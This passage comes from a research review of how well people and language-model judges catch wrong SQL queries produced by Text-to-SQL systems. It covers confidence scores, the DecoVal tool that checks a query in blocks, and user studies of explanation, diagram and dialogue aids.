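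Newer models do not always produce more reliable confidence scores. In Somov and Tutubalina's *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025), T5's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than GPT-4's or Llama 3's did. Asking a model how sure it is can produce even less reliable scores. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review its own queries and state its confidence, it stated at least 90% for 99% of them, but fewer than half were correct.

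Two other approaches look more promising. Richardson had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the queries and combined their scores, for an AUC of 82%. The combined score could also be read as a probability, since it differed from the actual share of correct queries by about 3 points on average. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each question five times and counted how many answers agreed with the one the user would see. Withholding that answer when at most one of the other four matched it caught 36% of the wrong answers on Spider and withheld only 4% of the correct ones. The students caught 48% of the wrong answers but rejected 30% of the correct ones, though the comparison is rough because they were judging a different model's mistakes. Checking for agreement also misses errors when a model misreads a question the same way all five times, and it could well return 2 sites every time.

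None of these studies showed the scores to users, so it is still unknown whether a better score would improve people's judgments of SQL. Rai and colleagues had no comparison group without a score, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the poor score helped or harmed those judgments.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight GPT-4o-mini answers to medical questions, half of them wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information reached the right answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people who saw one score for the whole answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group, who saw highlights on the words with the highest model uncertainty, agreed with the model more often (73% against 67%) but were no more accurate. A well-calibrated score for a database answer might do better,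 since the scores in this study were the model's own estimates, which tend to be too high, and participants could search the web. But the study gives little reason to assume that it would.

### What newer models and expert users might change

In Venkat and Anjali's test, GPT-5.1 got 92.6% of Spider questions right, compared with 57.9% for the students' T5-base. The scoring differed because Venkat and Anjali had another language model grade the answers and left out the unclear cases. GPT-5.1 scored 68.9% on the usual benchmark test, which checks whether the query results match and marks some correct answers wrong.

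If the students judged answers from a model that is right 92.6% of the time, and still rejected correct and wrong answers at the rates they did in the study, they would reject about 31 of every 100 answers, and 28 of those would be correct. About 6% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 7% if they accepted everything. On a difficult company database, where perhaps only 20% of answers are correct, about 75% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

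With a better model, people are likely to reject fewer answers, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Both changes would push the detection rate below 48%, but nobody has measured by how much.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. Recent user studies of Text-to-SQL have mostly examined other questions. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) measured how often people with varying knowledge of SQL completed a task with its interface, and *ARCS* (2026) had eight regular users of data compare two ways of clarifying a question. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), half of the 16 participants had less than a year's experience of SQL, but the task was to repair queries.

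The closest newer experiment, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), is about data analysis in general. Its 10 participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and did not program. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, wrote and ran code for eight tasks on a TV company's sales data. The participants read a plain English account of the methods and results, without the code, and listed any problems they found.

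These people had advantages that the students lacked. They used marketing data at work at least once a month. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and they had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and all 10 missed some of the serious ones.

Spotting some of the flaws took no technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tried only $1,000. Five of the 10 participants noticed. Eight of a new group of nine noticed when they read an account of the AI's work broken into clear steps, but clearer steps made little difference to how many people noticed most other flaws. Another task asked why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates, and most participants didn't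 notice that the AI's answer ignored holidays.

This makes it less likely that the students did badly only because they didn't know the subject. The marketing staff knew their subject but often failed to apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of analysis. But finding flaws in a long account of a statistical method is harder than deciding whether a single number looks right, so a manager who sees last month's sales every day might still spot a wrong total immediately. Every task in Virk and Liu's study also included at least one flaw, so their results cannot show how often such people would reject a correct analysis.

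## SQL readers who check a query whole or in parts

Someone who reads SQL can look for the mistake in the query itself instead of guessing from the result, but reading a long query from top to bottom is unreliable. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 20 students proficient in SQL caught only 4 of 11 errors this way. The same students caught 10 of 11 when they judged another query that a program had split into smaller ones, each with its own question to check. They accepted all six correct queries both ways.

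People who work with SQL already divide queries into parts on their own. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, 13 of the 16 participants traced a possible repair clause by clause, unprompted, and 12 matched phrases in the request with pieces of the SQL. Nine also altered the query to see what a fragment of it returned. DecoVal, the program by Zhang and colleagues, divides the query for the reader and requires a separate verdict on each piece, which makes it harder to skip any.

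### How DecoVal cuts a query

The researchers' own example is Q17 from TPC-H, a set of business queries that the industry body TPC publishes for comparing database systems. The database covers seven years of orders. Its `part` table lists products, and each row of `lineitem` is one line of an order, with a part, a quantity and a price. The question concerns parts of one brand and container type. It asks for the average yearly revenue from order lines whose quantity is below 20% of the average for the same part. With small changes for readability, the query is:

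```sql
SELECT SUM(li.l_extendedprice) / 7.0
FROM part p JOIN lineitem li ON li.l_partkey = p.p_partkey
WHERE p.p_brand = 'Brand#23' AND p.p_container = 'MED BOX'
  AND li.l_quantity < (
    SELECT 0.2 * AVG(l.l_quantity)
    FROM lineitem l
    WHERE l.l_partkey = p.p_partkey);
```

The inner query is a correlated subquery, meaning it uses a value from the current row of the outer query. Here that value is the part, so each part gets its own average. Someone reading the query whole has to track which parts qualify, how the threshold changes from part to part, and what the final sum includes.

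DecoVal cuts Q17 into four blocks. For the SQL above they would look roughly like this:

| Block | What it should return | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| `eligible` | The parts with this brand and container | `SELECT p_partkey FROM part WHERE p_brand = 'Brand#23' AND p_container = 'MED BOX'` |
| `threshold(x)` | 20% of the average quantity for part x | `SELECT 0.2 * AVG(l_quantity) FROM lineitem WHERE l_partkey = x` |
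| `small_lines` | Order lines for eligible parts that fall below the part's threshold | `SELECT li.l_extendedprice FROM eligible e JOIN lineitem li ON li.l_partkey = e.p_partkey WHERE li.l_quantity < threshold(e.p_partkey)` |
| `revenue` | The total price of those lines, per year | `SELECT SUM(l_extendedprice) / 7.0 FROM small_lines` |

Putting each block back where another block uses it gives the original query again.

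Suppose the language model had left out the condition `l.l_partkey = p.p_partkey` in the inner query. The query would still run, but it would compare the quantity in every order line with 20% of the average over all parts. If the database holds two parts with equally many order lines, and customers order about 40 of part A at a time and about 4 of part B, the thresholds should be 8 and 0.8. The faulty query uses 4.4 for both, so an ordinary order for four of part B counts as small. The inner `SELECT` still looks like a sensible threshold within the whole query, but the mismatch is obvious when it is in a block of its own, because the reader is looking for the threshold of a given part and the SQL takes no part as input.

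The check only works if the question is precise. TPC's description refers to the "average lineitem quantity of such parts", which could mean a single average across all parts of that brand and container. A reader given that wording could reasonably reject the correct query. Zhang and colleagues reworded the question to say that each part has its own average.

DecoVal produces the blocks and the judging task in four steps:

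1. It turns the query into a plan of joins, filters and other operations, and finds the places where it can cut. It may reorder inner joins and move filters within one `SELECT`, since neither changes the result. It leaves the rest of the query as the model wrote it, mistakes included.
2. It scores the possible ways of cutting and picks the one that it expects a given reader to judge most reliably.
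3. A language model writes a sub-question for each block except the last, which gets the user's original question. The model works from that question, the schema, the block's output columns and the blocks that use its output. It does not see the block's own SQL, so it cannot simply describe a mistake as if the user had wanted it. A separate call to a language model describes what each block's inputs contain.
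4. The reader accepts or rejects every block, and a single rejection rejects the whole query.

The second step scores blocks on the assumption that a reader can handle only so much SQL at a time. The default limits for a block include two inner joins, three conditions and 150 tokens. A block within every limit has no complexity penalty. For each limit a block exceeds, DecoVal multiplies its score by 2^(−excess/limit). A block with four inner joins scores half, and if it also has six conditions, it scores a quarter. Splitting it into two blocks, each with two inner joins and three conditions, would remove both penalties.

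A block also loses some of its score if its output means little to a reader, which a language model rates for each possible block. In Q17, for example, the two filters could apply to the table of parts, which gives "the eligible parts", something the question names. They could also apply after parts are joined with order lines, but the resulting table is much harder to describe.

The score for a way of cutting a query is the product of its blocks' scores, less about 0.1% for each block. This penalty is tiny, and DecoVal stops cutting mainly because another cut gains nothing once every block is within the limits. The researchers set those limits from their own judgment and earlier work on which SQL people and language models get wrong, without fitting them to any reader's verdicts. The scores can therefore rank ways of cutting a query but do not predict anyone's accuracy. Their product would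 be a lower bound on the chance of judging the query correctly if each block's score were the true probability of a correct verdict and mistakes on different blocks were independent.

### Why correct blocks make a correct query

If every block correctly answers its sub-question, the whole query answers the user's question. The blocks that read only the database's own tables then produce the output that the next block's reader was told to expect. If the next block is correct given those inputs, its output is also as expected, and so on up to the last block, whose sub-question is the user's question. A wrong query must therefore contain at least one faulty block, and a reader who judges every block correctly will reject it.

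Zhang and colleagues prove this under these conditions:

- The blocks, put back together, return the same result as the candidate query on every database that the schema's rules allow.
- The description of each input matches the sub-question of the block that produces it.
- Any fact that the reader may rely on, such as "each eligible part appears once", follows from the schema and the earlier sub-questions.
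- The last block's sub-question is the original question.

DecoVal can enforce most of this automatically. For example, it reassembles the blocks and checks that they give the original plan. The match between descriptions and sub-questions is the weak point, because it depends on what language models write. The guarantee also doesn't cover rejections, since a careful reader may reject a block of a correct query if the language model wrote a bad sub-question for it.

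The language model acting as judge missed the left-join error described earlier when it checked the query in blocks, because the join and the later grouping were in separate blocks. It rejected the query when given all of it at once.

A version with the shop's tables, plus a `month` column, shows how this can happen. The manager wants the number of orders in each month, and the query has two blocks:

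| Block | Sub-question | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_orders` | List every customer with any orders they placed | `SELECT c.name, o.id, o.month FROM customers c LEFT JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id` |
| `monthly` | Count the orders in each month | `SELECT month, COUNT(id) FROM customer_orders GROUP BY month` |

The left join keeps Cleo, who has no orders, with NULL for the order and month. `COUNT(id)` correctly ignores the missing order, but `GROUP BY` makes a group for the missing month, so the manager gets a row for March with 3 orders and one with no month and 0 orders. The proof still holds, because its conditions require an accurate description of the second block's inputs. A description that mentioned rows without a month would have exposed the error, but readers can easily miss that "every customer with any orders they placed" includes those rows.

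### What the students judged

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 volunteered. The two questions came from a part of BEAVER about university departments and their courses, and neither required inside knowledge. The researchers gave the columns clearer names and reworded the questions so that each had only one right answer. Everyone judged a query for question 1 first, then one for question 2. Half saw the first query whole and the second in blocks, and the other half saw the reverse.

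Question 1 asked for the engineering departments with more than 50 enrolments in total, and for each department's most popular subject in one term. Question 2 asked for every subject offered that term, labelled by whether its enrolment was high, low or average for its department. Each question had two wrong queries:

| Question | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The subquery that finds a department's highest enrolment has no filter for the term | A department that reached its highest enrolment only in another term drops out of the list |
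| 1 | `LIMIT 1` after sorting by enrolment | Only one of several tied subjects appears |
| 2 | The query tests for "average" (at least 90% of the department's average) before it tests for "high" | No subject ever gets the label "high" |
| 2 | Division of one integer by another | The department's average loses its decimals |

These errors may have been easier to catch than most, because two of the four broke an explicit instruction. Question 1 required a list of every tied subject, and both questions ruled out rounded answers. People at work seldom specify how to handle ties or rounding.

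| | Whole query | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, question 1 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Errors caught, question 2 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Errors caught, both questions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Exact 95% interval for the detection rate | 11% to 69% | 59% to 99.8% |
| Correct queries rejected | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Exact 95% interval for the false-rejection rate | 0% to 46% | 0% to 46% |
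| Median time on a correct query | 15.8 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Median time on a wrong query | 8.1 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| Median time, all queries | 8.8 minutes | 13.7 minutes |

The 36% caught by readers who checked whole queries is lower than the 48% that non-programmers caught from results alone in Rai and colleagues' experiment. But the non-programmers were students judging much simpler questions, and they also rejected many correct answers.

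Students took about four minutes per block on both questions. The median time for a whole query was 12.1 minutes on question 1 and 6.5 minutes on question 2. Part of that difference arose because everyone answered question 1 first and had to learn the schema while doing it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that blocks took longer on wrong queries because students who found the error in a whole query stopped reading, while students with blocks had to judge the remaining ones as well. In practice, a reader could stop at the first rejected block. But early stopping can't be the full explanation, because only four students rejected a wrong query that they saw whole. At least six of the 11 verdicts on those queries took no longer than the median of 8.1 minutes, so at least two students accepted a wrong query within that time, which is about half the median for a correct query. The blocks may have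 helped partly by making it harder to approve a query in a hurry.

The block a student rejected also gave some indication of where the error was. In nine of the ten rejections, it was either the faulty block or one that used the faulty block's output. This is a loose criterion, since a random rejection would often meet it in a query with only a few blocks. The students' written reasons are better evidence that they usually understood what was wrong. Across both formats, they named the actual defect in 12 of their 14 rejections of wrong queries.

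### How far to trust the gain

If all the verdicts were independent, a difference as large as 4 of 11 against 10 of 11 would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The corresponding figures are 24% for question 1 alone and 17% for question 2 alone, so neither result would be convincing on its own.

The larger weakness is that there were only four wrong queries. Even if students did better with blocks on all four, a sign test that counted each query once would give a p-value of 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that DecoVal helped these students with these queries, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain would be on other queries. A few errors like the left-join one would have shrunk the gain.

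Only 9% of the invited students volunteered, and since the study involved reading long queries, they were probably more confident with SQL than the rest. Weaker readers might gain more from checking a query in blocks if a whole query overwhelms them, or less if they can't judge a single block either.

There is even less evidence on correct queries. The results cover only 34 of the students' 40 verdicts, and the other six were presumably on the two correct queries that the researchers dropped. Even one or two false rejections among those six would have changed how well the students appeared to judge correct queries.

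It is also unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the query. Students who saw blocks got several other kinds of help:

- sub-questions that restated the user's request piece by piece
- descriptions of what each block's inputs contained
- facts about the data, for example that a join could not duplicate rows
- a separate verdict to give on every block

The sub-questions alone could explain much of the result. For the query that found a department's highest enrolment without filtering by term, a language model that knew the user's question but had not seen the faulty SQL would probably write a sub-question that mentioned the term. The student would then only have to notice that the SQL left it out. A student who saw the whole query had to work out that this subquery needed the filter, even though the same filter appeared elsewhere. Plain-language explanations of each step might help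 in a similar way without splitting the query. Zhang and colleagues had no group that saw the whole query with the sub-questions beside it, and no group that saw blocks of SQL without sub-questions.

This help also depends on how well the language model understood the question. The researchers made both questions unusually precise, which makes good sub-questions easier to write. On a vague question, the model would have to choose an interpretation, and readers might then check the SQL against a request the user never made.

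### Smaller blocks and more judgments

Small blocks are easier to judge, but each one is another chance to reject a correct query. If a reader wrongly rejects 5% of correct blocks, and these mistakes are independent, they will reject 19% of correct queries with four blocks and 34% of those with eight. The student experiment could easily have missed this effect, because readers who wrongly reject 19% of correct queries would still accept all six correct ones 29% of the time.

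Zhang and colleagues could study the trade-off on a larger scale with language models as judges. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 305 queries mentioned earlier:

| What the model judged | Wrong queries rejected (of 243) | Correct queries accepted (of 62) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query, once | 61 (25%) | 55 | 56.9% |
| Whole query, once for each block DecoVal would make | 83 (34%) | 55 | 61.4% |
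| DecoVal's blocks | 97 (40%) | 53 | 62.7% |
| Random blocks, same number | 95 (39%) | 52 | 61.5% |
| Blocks cut wherever the SQL has a subquery or named step | 102 (42%) | 46 | 58.1% |

The model caught 36 more errors when it checked queries in blocks than when it read each whole query once. But 22 of those 36 could have come just from asking the model more times. When it judged each whole query several times, and one rejection was enough to reject the query, it caught 83 errors with no additional false rejections. The student experiment did not include a comparison of this kind, such as a second reading of the whole query.

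DecoVal's careful choice of where to cut made little difference for this judge. With random cuts and sub-questions written in the same way, the judge caught only two fewer errors and accepted one fewer correct query. People might be more sensitive to awkward blocks than a language model is, but nobody has tested that. Blocks raised the detection rate by 10 to 13 points in the simpler half of the queries and by 17 to 20 points in the more complex half.

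All three models tested rejected more queries when the blocks were smaller. Halving the limits on block size raised the average number of blocks per query from 4.0 to 7.9. With these smaller blocks, the models caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the errors than they did with whole queries, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, balanced accuracy varied by less than 3 points across all the block sizes, including the whole query, so using blocks did not make these two models much better at telling correct queries from incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but only with the default limits.

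The trade-off was even larger when GPT-5.6 Sol tested each block on made-up data, a method from Alrashed and colleagues. It caught 220 of the 243 errors, up from 188 when it tested whole queries the same way. But it rejected 46 of the 62 correct queries, up from 33, and balanced accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.4%.

Blocks did not make the students reject any correct queries, but six verdicts are too few to rule out a similar trade-off for people.

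A reader could also check a query both ways. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 13 errors in whole queries that it missed in blocks. Some of these, like the left-join error, were in how the steps fitted together. Rejecting a query if it failed either check caught 110 errors, with at most two more false rejections than checking blocks alone. A person would have to read the whole query after judging the blocks, which already takes a quarter of an hour. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination with the students.

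The 36% for students and the 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different sets of queries, so they do not show that people read SQL better than the model does. The students judged wrong queries for two reworded questions with clear column names. Most of the model's queries were for a different BEAVER database with 175 tables, and some of the questions required knowledge of the organisation.

The researchers also used different methods in the two experiments to decide which queries were wrong. In the experiment with students, they could name the error in each wrong query. In the experiment with language models, they relied on the benchmarks' own scoring, which can make a judge look worse than it is when the gold queries are faulty, as described earlier.

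## Explanations, diagrams and dialogue as aids to checking

With DecoVal, people still have to read SQL, though only a block at a time. Other tools turn the query into words, a diagram or a conversation so that people who know little or no SQL can check it. Most tests of these tools also let participants change the query and count only how many queries are correct at the end, so it is hard to tell how often participants approved a wrong one.

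### Choosing among explained candidates

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018), an early study, comes closest to measuring verdicts alone. It asked 35 crowd workers to pick the right query for questions about Wikipedia tables. The queries were in lambda DCS, a formal language that works on one table at a time, and came from a statistical parser rather than a language model. Some of the parser's mistakes were crude. For example, when a question asked for the difference between two players' award counts, its top query subtracted one player's count from itself.

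Workers saw each candidate query as a description in English and as highlighting on the table. For the question "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?", one candidate's description was "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece". In the table, the cells that supplied the answer were coloured, other cells the query had examined were framed, and the rest of the columns it used had a lighter highlight.

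When two different queries highlight the same cells, users can tell them apart only by the wording of the explanations. The explanations can also reveal a wrong query that returns the right answer. For a question about a team's last year in a certain league, two candidate queries returned 2004. The correct one took the latest year in that league, while the other took the earliest year among the rows with the highest entry in a cup column.

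Each worker judged 20 questions. For each one they saw seven candidates in random order and marked the correct one, or "None" if all seven were wrong. They succeeded in 78.4% of the 700 cases, but this figure combines two different tasks:

| | A correct candidate was on the list | No candidate was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 392 | 308 |
| Successes | 312 (80%) picked it | about 237 (77%) marked "None" |
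| Failures | 80 (20%) | about 71 (23%) chose a wrong query |

The last column is calculated from the published totals, since every success was either a correct pick or a correct "None". When every candidate was wrong, workers therefore still approved one about 23% of the time.

The totals also give a rough idea of how many approved queries were wrong. Berant and colleagues scored a combined method that used the parser's first choice whenever a worker marked "None". It got 29 more cases right, because in those cases the worker had rejected a correct query. In the other 51 failures with a correct query on the list, the worker may have picked a wrong query or mistakenly marked "None". Between 19% and 28% of approved queries were therefore wrong, compared with 63% of the parser's first choices.

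These workers did much better than the students in Rai and colleagues' experiment, who caught 48% of wrong answers and did no better when they saw plain English steps. One likely reason is that seeing seven candidates side by side makes their differences obvious. If one subtracts Lake Erie's shipwrecks from Lake Huron's and another subtracts Lake Superior's, the reader knows what to check. The questions also concerned a single table that workers could look at. Someone using a Text-to-SQL tool usually gets one candidate and a database too large to look through.

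In a separate test, 20 workers answered 20 questions each. Ten saw explanations in words with highlights, and ten saw the words alone. Highlights cut the average time from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes (34%) and the median from 20.7 to 16.6 minutes (20%), and the two groups were equally accurate. With groups this small, a few slow readers could explain part of the difference in averages.

### Steps in plain English

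Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, present STEPS, a tool that translates each clause of a SQL query by fixed rules. It lists the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out. For the shop's faulty March query, which counts orders instead of customers, the user would see roughly this:

1. In table customers and table orders.
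2. Keep the records where the order date is between 1 March and 31 March 2026.
3. Return the number of records.

The mistake is in step 3, but the user will notice it only by realising that each record is now an order and that Ana has two. The fixed rules do have the advantage of always describing the SQL as written, whereas a language model's explanation may describe what the user asked for instead.

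SQLucid, which builds on STEPS, also shows the rows that remain after each step. Clicking step 2 would show Ana twice and Ben once, which makes the double count much easier to spot. When the user points at a table or column name in the explanation, the tool highlights it in the database. In both tools, the user corrects a query by rewriting a step in ordinary words, and the tool then changes the corresponding part of the SQL.

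Some errors are hard to see in any description of the query. *SQLucid* reports that its lead author tried 100 tasks with the tool and failed five because of misunderstandings. One query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". A step in an explanation that says "keep the records where citizenship is French" would still sound correct.

*DIY* (Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021), short for Debug-It-Yourself, is one of two older alternatives to these two tools. It combines an explanation of the query with a small sample of the database and links between words in the question and parts of the SQL. If a link is wrong, the user can pick another from a drop-down menu. For the March query, the links for "customers", "ordered" and "March" would all look right. Twelve people tried DIY in an exploratory study, but according to Tian and colleagues, the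 paper gave no objective measures such as completion rates or times.

The other competing system, MISP, uses a dialogue in which it asks multiple-choice questions, such as whether the query should use a certain column, and adjusts the SQL to fit the answers. It does not explain the SQL, so a user who cannot read the March query would have little basis for answering when MISP asked whether it was correct.

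Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with DIY and MISP in a study of 24 people, and *SQLucid* reports a similar comparison with 30 people. In both studies, each participant had ten minutes with each of three tools to work on eight questions from the Spider benchmark. Participants typed a question, checked the query that came back, and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. They could also skip a task.

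| | MISP | DIY | The researchers' new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STEPS study, 24 people** | | | |
| Tasks finished, of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Finished correctly | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Finished with a wrong query | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of finished tasks correct | 57% | 68% | 86% |
| **SQLucid study, 30 people** | | | |
| Tasks finished, of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of finished tasks correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
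| Confidence in the query, out of 7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

The new tools clearly did best, but the percentages can mislead because they exclude tasks that people skipped or never reached. MISP's users had the lowest percentage of correct queries, yet they produced fewer wrong queries than DIY's users did, because they finished fewer tasks.

In the *SQLucid* study, someone who accepted every first query would have been right about 48% of the time with SQLucid or DIY and 51% of the time with MISP. Compared with these baselines, MISP's 56% is a small gain and SQLucid's 85% is a large one. DIY's users were fairly confident, at 5.3 out of 7, although a third of their final queries were wrong.

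The two studies may share some participants or data, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The average session lasted 79 minutes in both, their results for MISP and DIY are almost identical, and both papers quote a participant called P12 making nearly the same remark about learning SQL.

In a smaller test with eight people, 81.6% of the tasks they finished were correct when they had only the written steps. With the highlighting and intermediate rows added, the figure was 84.3%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The average number of tasks finished rose more, from 4.9 to 6.4 out of eight. The extra features seem to have helped mainly with speed, much as highlighted cells did for the crowd workers.

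### Noticing an error and repairing it

When the first query is wrong, a person has to notice the error and then get the tool to repair it, and a low score can come from either step. Tian and colleagues tested repair on its own by replacing the person with a program that had the gold query and so could detect every error. They started from a model that got 57.6% of Spider questions right, and measured how many queries were right after the program had used each tool.

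The figure rose to only 64.7% with DIY and 64.4% with MISP. Even a user who never missed an error could have repaired only about one in six wrong queries with either tool. DIY's menus, for example, can replace a wrong column but cannot add a missing clause. The figure reached 97.9% with STEPS, but the program had an unusual advantage in that case because it wrote its corrections by paraphrasing a description of the correct SQL.

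DIY's low score with real people is therefore weak evidence about its explanations. Some participants may have understood what was wrong but found no menu that could fix it. They would then have had to skip the task or submit a query they knew was wrong, and *SQLucid* does not separate such submissions from errors that participants missed.

*IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) tested a different kind of explanation, and its results make it possible to roughly separate noticing errors from repairing them. GPT-3.5 turned each query back into a question, which the user could compare with the original. When one user asked for the area code where the most people voted, the tool returned "In what state did the highest number of voters cast their votes?", which revealed the error by referring to a state instead of an area code.

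Whether GPT-3.5's restatement of the March query revealed the mistake would depend on its wording. "How many orders did customers place in March?" reveals it, while "How many customers placed orders in March?" hides it. GPT-3.5 was given the user's question along with the SQL and told to imitate the question's style, so there was some risk that it would use wording like the second.

Yan and colleagues manually checked 30 restated questions written for incorrect SQL queries. All but one described the SQL accurately, but only 51.7% of the accurate ones made the error easy to find. A short restatement can describe a query accurately but omit the detail that makes the query wrong.

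In the user study, ten beginners worked with IntelliExplain and ten others with ordinary GPT-3.5, which showed them the code. Both groups got the same ten SQL questions, and the first query was always wrong. IntelliExplain's users did the following:

- They gave the tool at least one piece of feedback in 53% of cases, which suggests that they had noticed something wrong.
- They ended up with a correct query in 21.9% of cases, or roughly two fifths of those in which they gave feedback.

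The remaining 47% include wrong queries that people accepted at first sight and ones they gave up on, so the false-acceptance rate for first queries was at most about 47%. Yan and colleagues do not report the rate itself. People may also have accepted a revised query that was still wrong.

Even when users said what was wrong and how to fix it, GPT-3.5 produced a correct query only 36% of the time, compared with 26% when they rephrased their question instead. A newer model would probably follow such corrections much better, but a vague restatement would still be just as hard to check.

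The group with ordinary GPT-3.5 succeeded in 10.3% of cases. Yan and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.043), but their published averages and standard deviations give a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. The comparison also favoured IntelliExplain slightly, because only its users could see the query's results. This probably made little difference, since all ten said they relied on the explanations and not the results when correcting SQL.

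### Diagrams, dialogue and editing by hand

None of these studies compared its tool with simply editing the SQL. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, did. Their 26 participants ranged from people with no SQL to experienced users, and each had 45 minutes to correct as many queries as possible. Every query was a real mistake by one of three older models on Spider. At random, participants got either no aid or one of three:

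- a version of DIY, with step-by-step explanations, intermediate results and drop-down menus
- SQLVis, which draws the query as a graph of tables, columns and the keys that link them
- MISP, as a chatbot

For the March query, a diagram like SQLVis's would show the `customers` and `orders` tables linked by customer id. This helps a reader check that the query joins the right tables. But the link is correct here, and it doesn't show that the query will count Ana twice.

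| | No aid | DIY | SQLVis diagram | MISP dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries repaired correctly | 55% | 56% | 60% | 53% |
| Average time for a correct repair | 110 seconds | 111 seconds | 116 seconds | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) were not statistically significant. On easy queries, however, editing by hand was significantly faster than using an aid: it took 32 seconds on average, compared with 56 for DIY, 79 for the diagram and 96 for the dialogue. Opening an explanation takes time and doesn't help if the mistake is already obvious.

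The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Participants averaged 22 queries each, or about 140 in total for each condition. Even if these attempts were independent, the diagram's 5-point advantage would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

The way Ning and colleagues sorted the attempts may also have hidden a benefit of the aids. They counted an attempt as unaided if the participant had an aid but did not use it, which happened in about a quarter of the attempts with DIY or the diagram and in more than half of those with the chatbot. Participants probably ignored the aids most often when the error was easy to see. If so, the sorting moved easy queries into the unaided group and left harder ones in the aided groups.

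Thirteen of the 26 participants ranked DIY as the most useful of the four options, and nobody ranked it last. Most said it helped them find errors, but half said it was no use for fixing them. Sixteen ranked the chatbot last. When one participant asked the chatbot to change a column in the `SELECT` clause, it also changed the column in the join.

Other studies of diagrams and dialogue measure different outcomes. The 2020 paper that introduced QueryVis, another tool that draws the logical structure of a query, reports that it helps people understand complicated SQL faster. Someone can understand a query quickly and still not notice that it differs from the request, though faster reading could leave more time for checking. The task-completion rates in the *PleaSQLarify* study also don't show how many people would have approved a wrong query.

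### Why the results seem to disagree

*SQLucid* reports a large benefit from its explanations, while Ning and colleagues found no significant benefit from any aid they tested. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Ning and colleagues ran their comparison before SQLucid existed. Both studies tested versions of DIY and MISP, and DIY outperformed MISP in both, though by only 3 points in Ning and colleagues' study.

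The scores are also on different scales, because all the queries in the earlier study, by Ning and colleagues, started out wrong, compared with about half in the other. If people left the correct half alone and repaired 56% of the rest, the repair rate with DIY in the earlier study, about 77% of their final queries would be correct, with no change in skill or tools.

Ning and colleagues suggest that aids looked better in earlier evaluations because those used easier errors. This explains the SQLucid result less well, because that study used SmBoP, one of the three models whose mistakes Ning and colleagues had collected, and included Spider's hardest category of questions, which they had left out. But the SQLucid study sampled its tasks at random, so many would have needed little or no repair, whereas Ning and colleagues used only incorrect queries.

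The baselines probably matter more. Anyone in the earlier study could ignore the aid and edit the SQL by hand, which is a good option for people who know some SQL. The *SQLucid* study had no group that edited by hand. Its participants used either SQLucid or one of two rival tools, which could repair only about one wrong query in six in the simulation. Half of the participants had never used SQL and might have gained little from editing by hand, but the study cannot show whether SQLucid would work better than hand editing for the other half.

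The researchers who reported the large benefits were testing their own tools. Three of the four *SQLucid* researchers also worked on the comparison by Ning and colleagues, where other people had designed all the aids. To make the later test fair, they gave all three tools the same underlying model and a similar appearance. But they had to rebuild DIY because its code was not public, and their version may lack refinements that the original had. All 30 participants preferred SQLucid. It may well be the best of the three, but some participants may have guessed that it was the researchers' own tool and favored it out of politeness.

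### The missing false-acceptance rates

None of the studies of SQL tools in this section reports how often people approved a wrong query. In most of them, the published figures combine such approvals with something else:

| Study | First queries that were wrong | Main score | Where approvals of wrong queries went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Not reported | Share of finished tasks correct | Counted together with failed repairs |
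| *SQLucid* | About half | Share of finished tasks correct | Counted together with failed repairs |
| Yan and colleagues | All | Share of cases with a correct final query | Counted together with failed repairs and tasks given up |
| Ning and colleagues | All | Share of attempted repairs that were correct | Left out if the participant changed nothing |

The last row matters most for estimating from these results how well people check SQL. A participant who believed a wrong query was right would have clicked "Next" without changing it. Ning and colleagues treated such cases, which made up less than 10% of the data, as skipped tasks and removed them. People might miss a larger share of errors at work, because the session was about fixing mistakes, and anyone who noticed that every query contained one would have kept looking until they found something to change.

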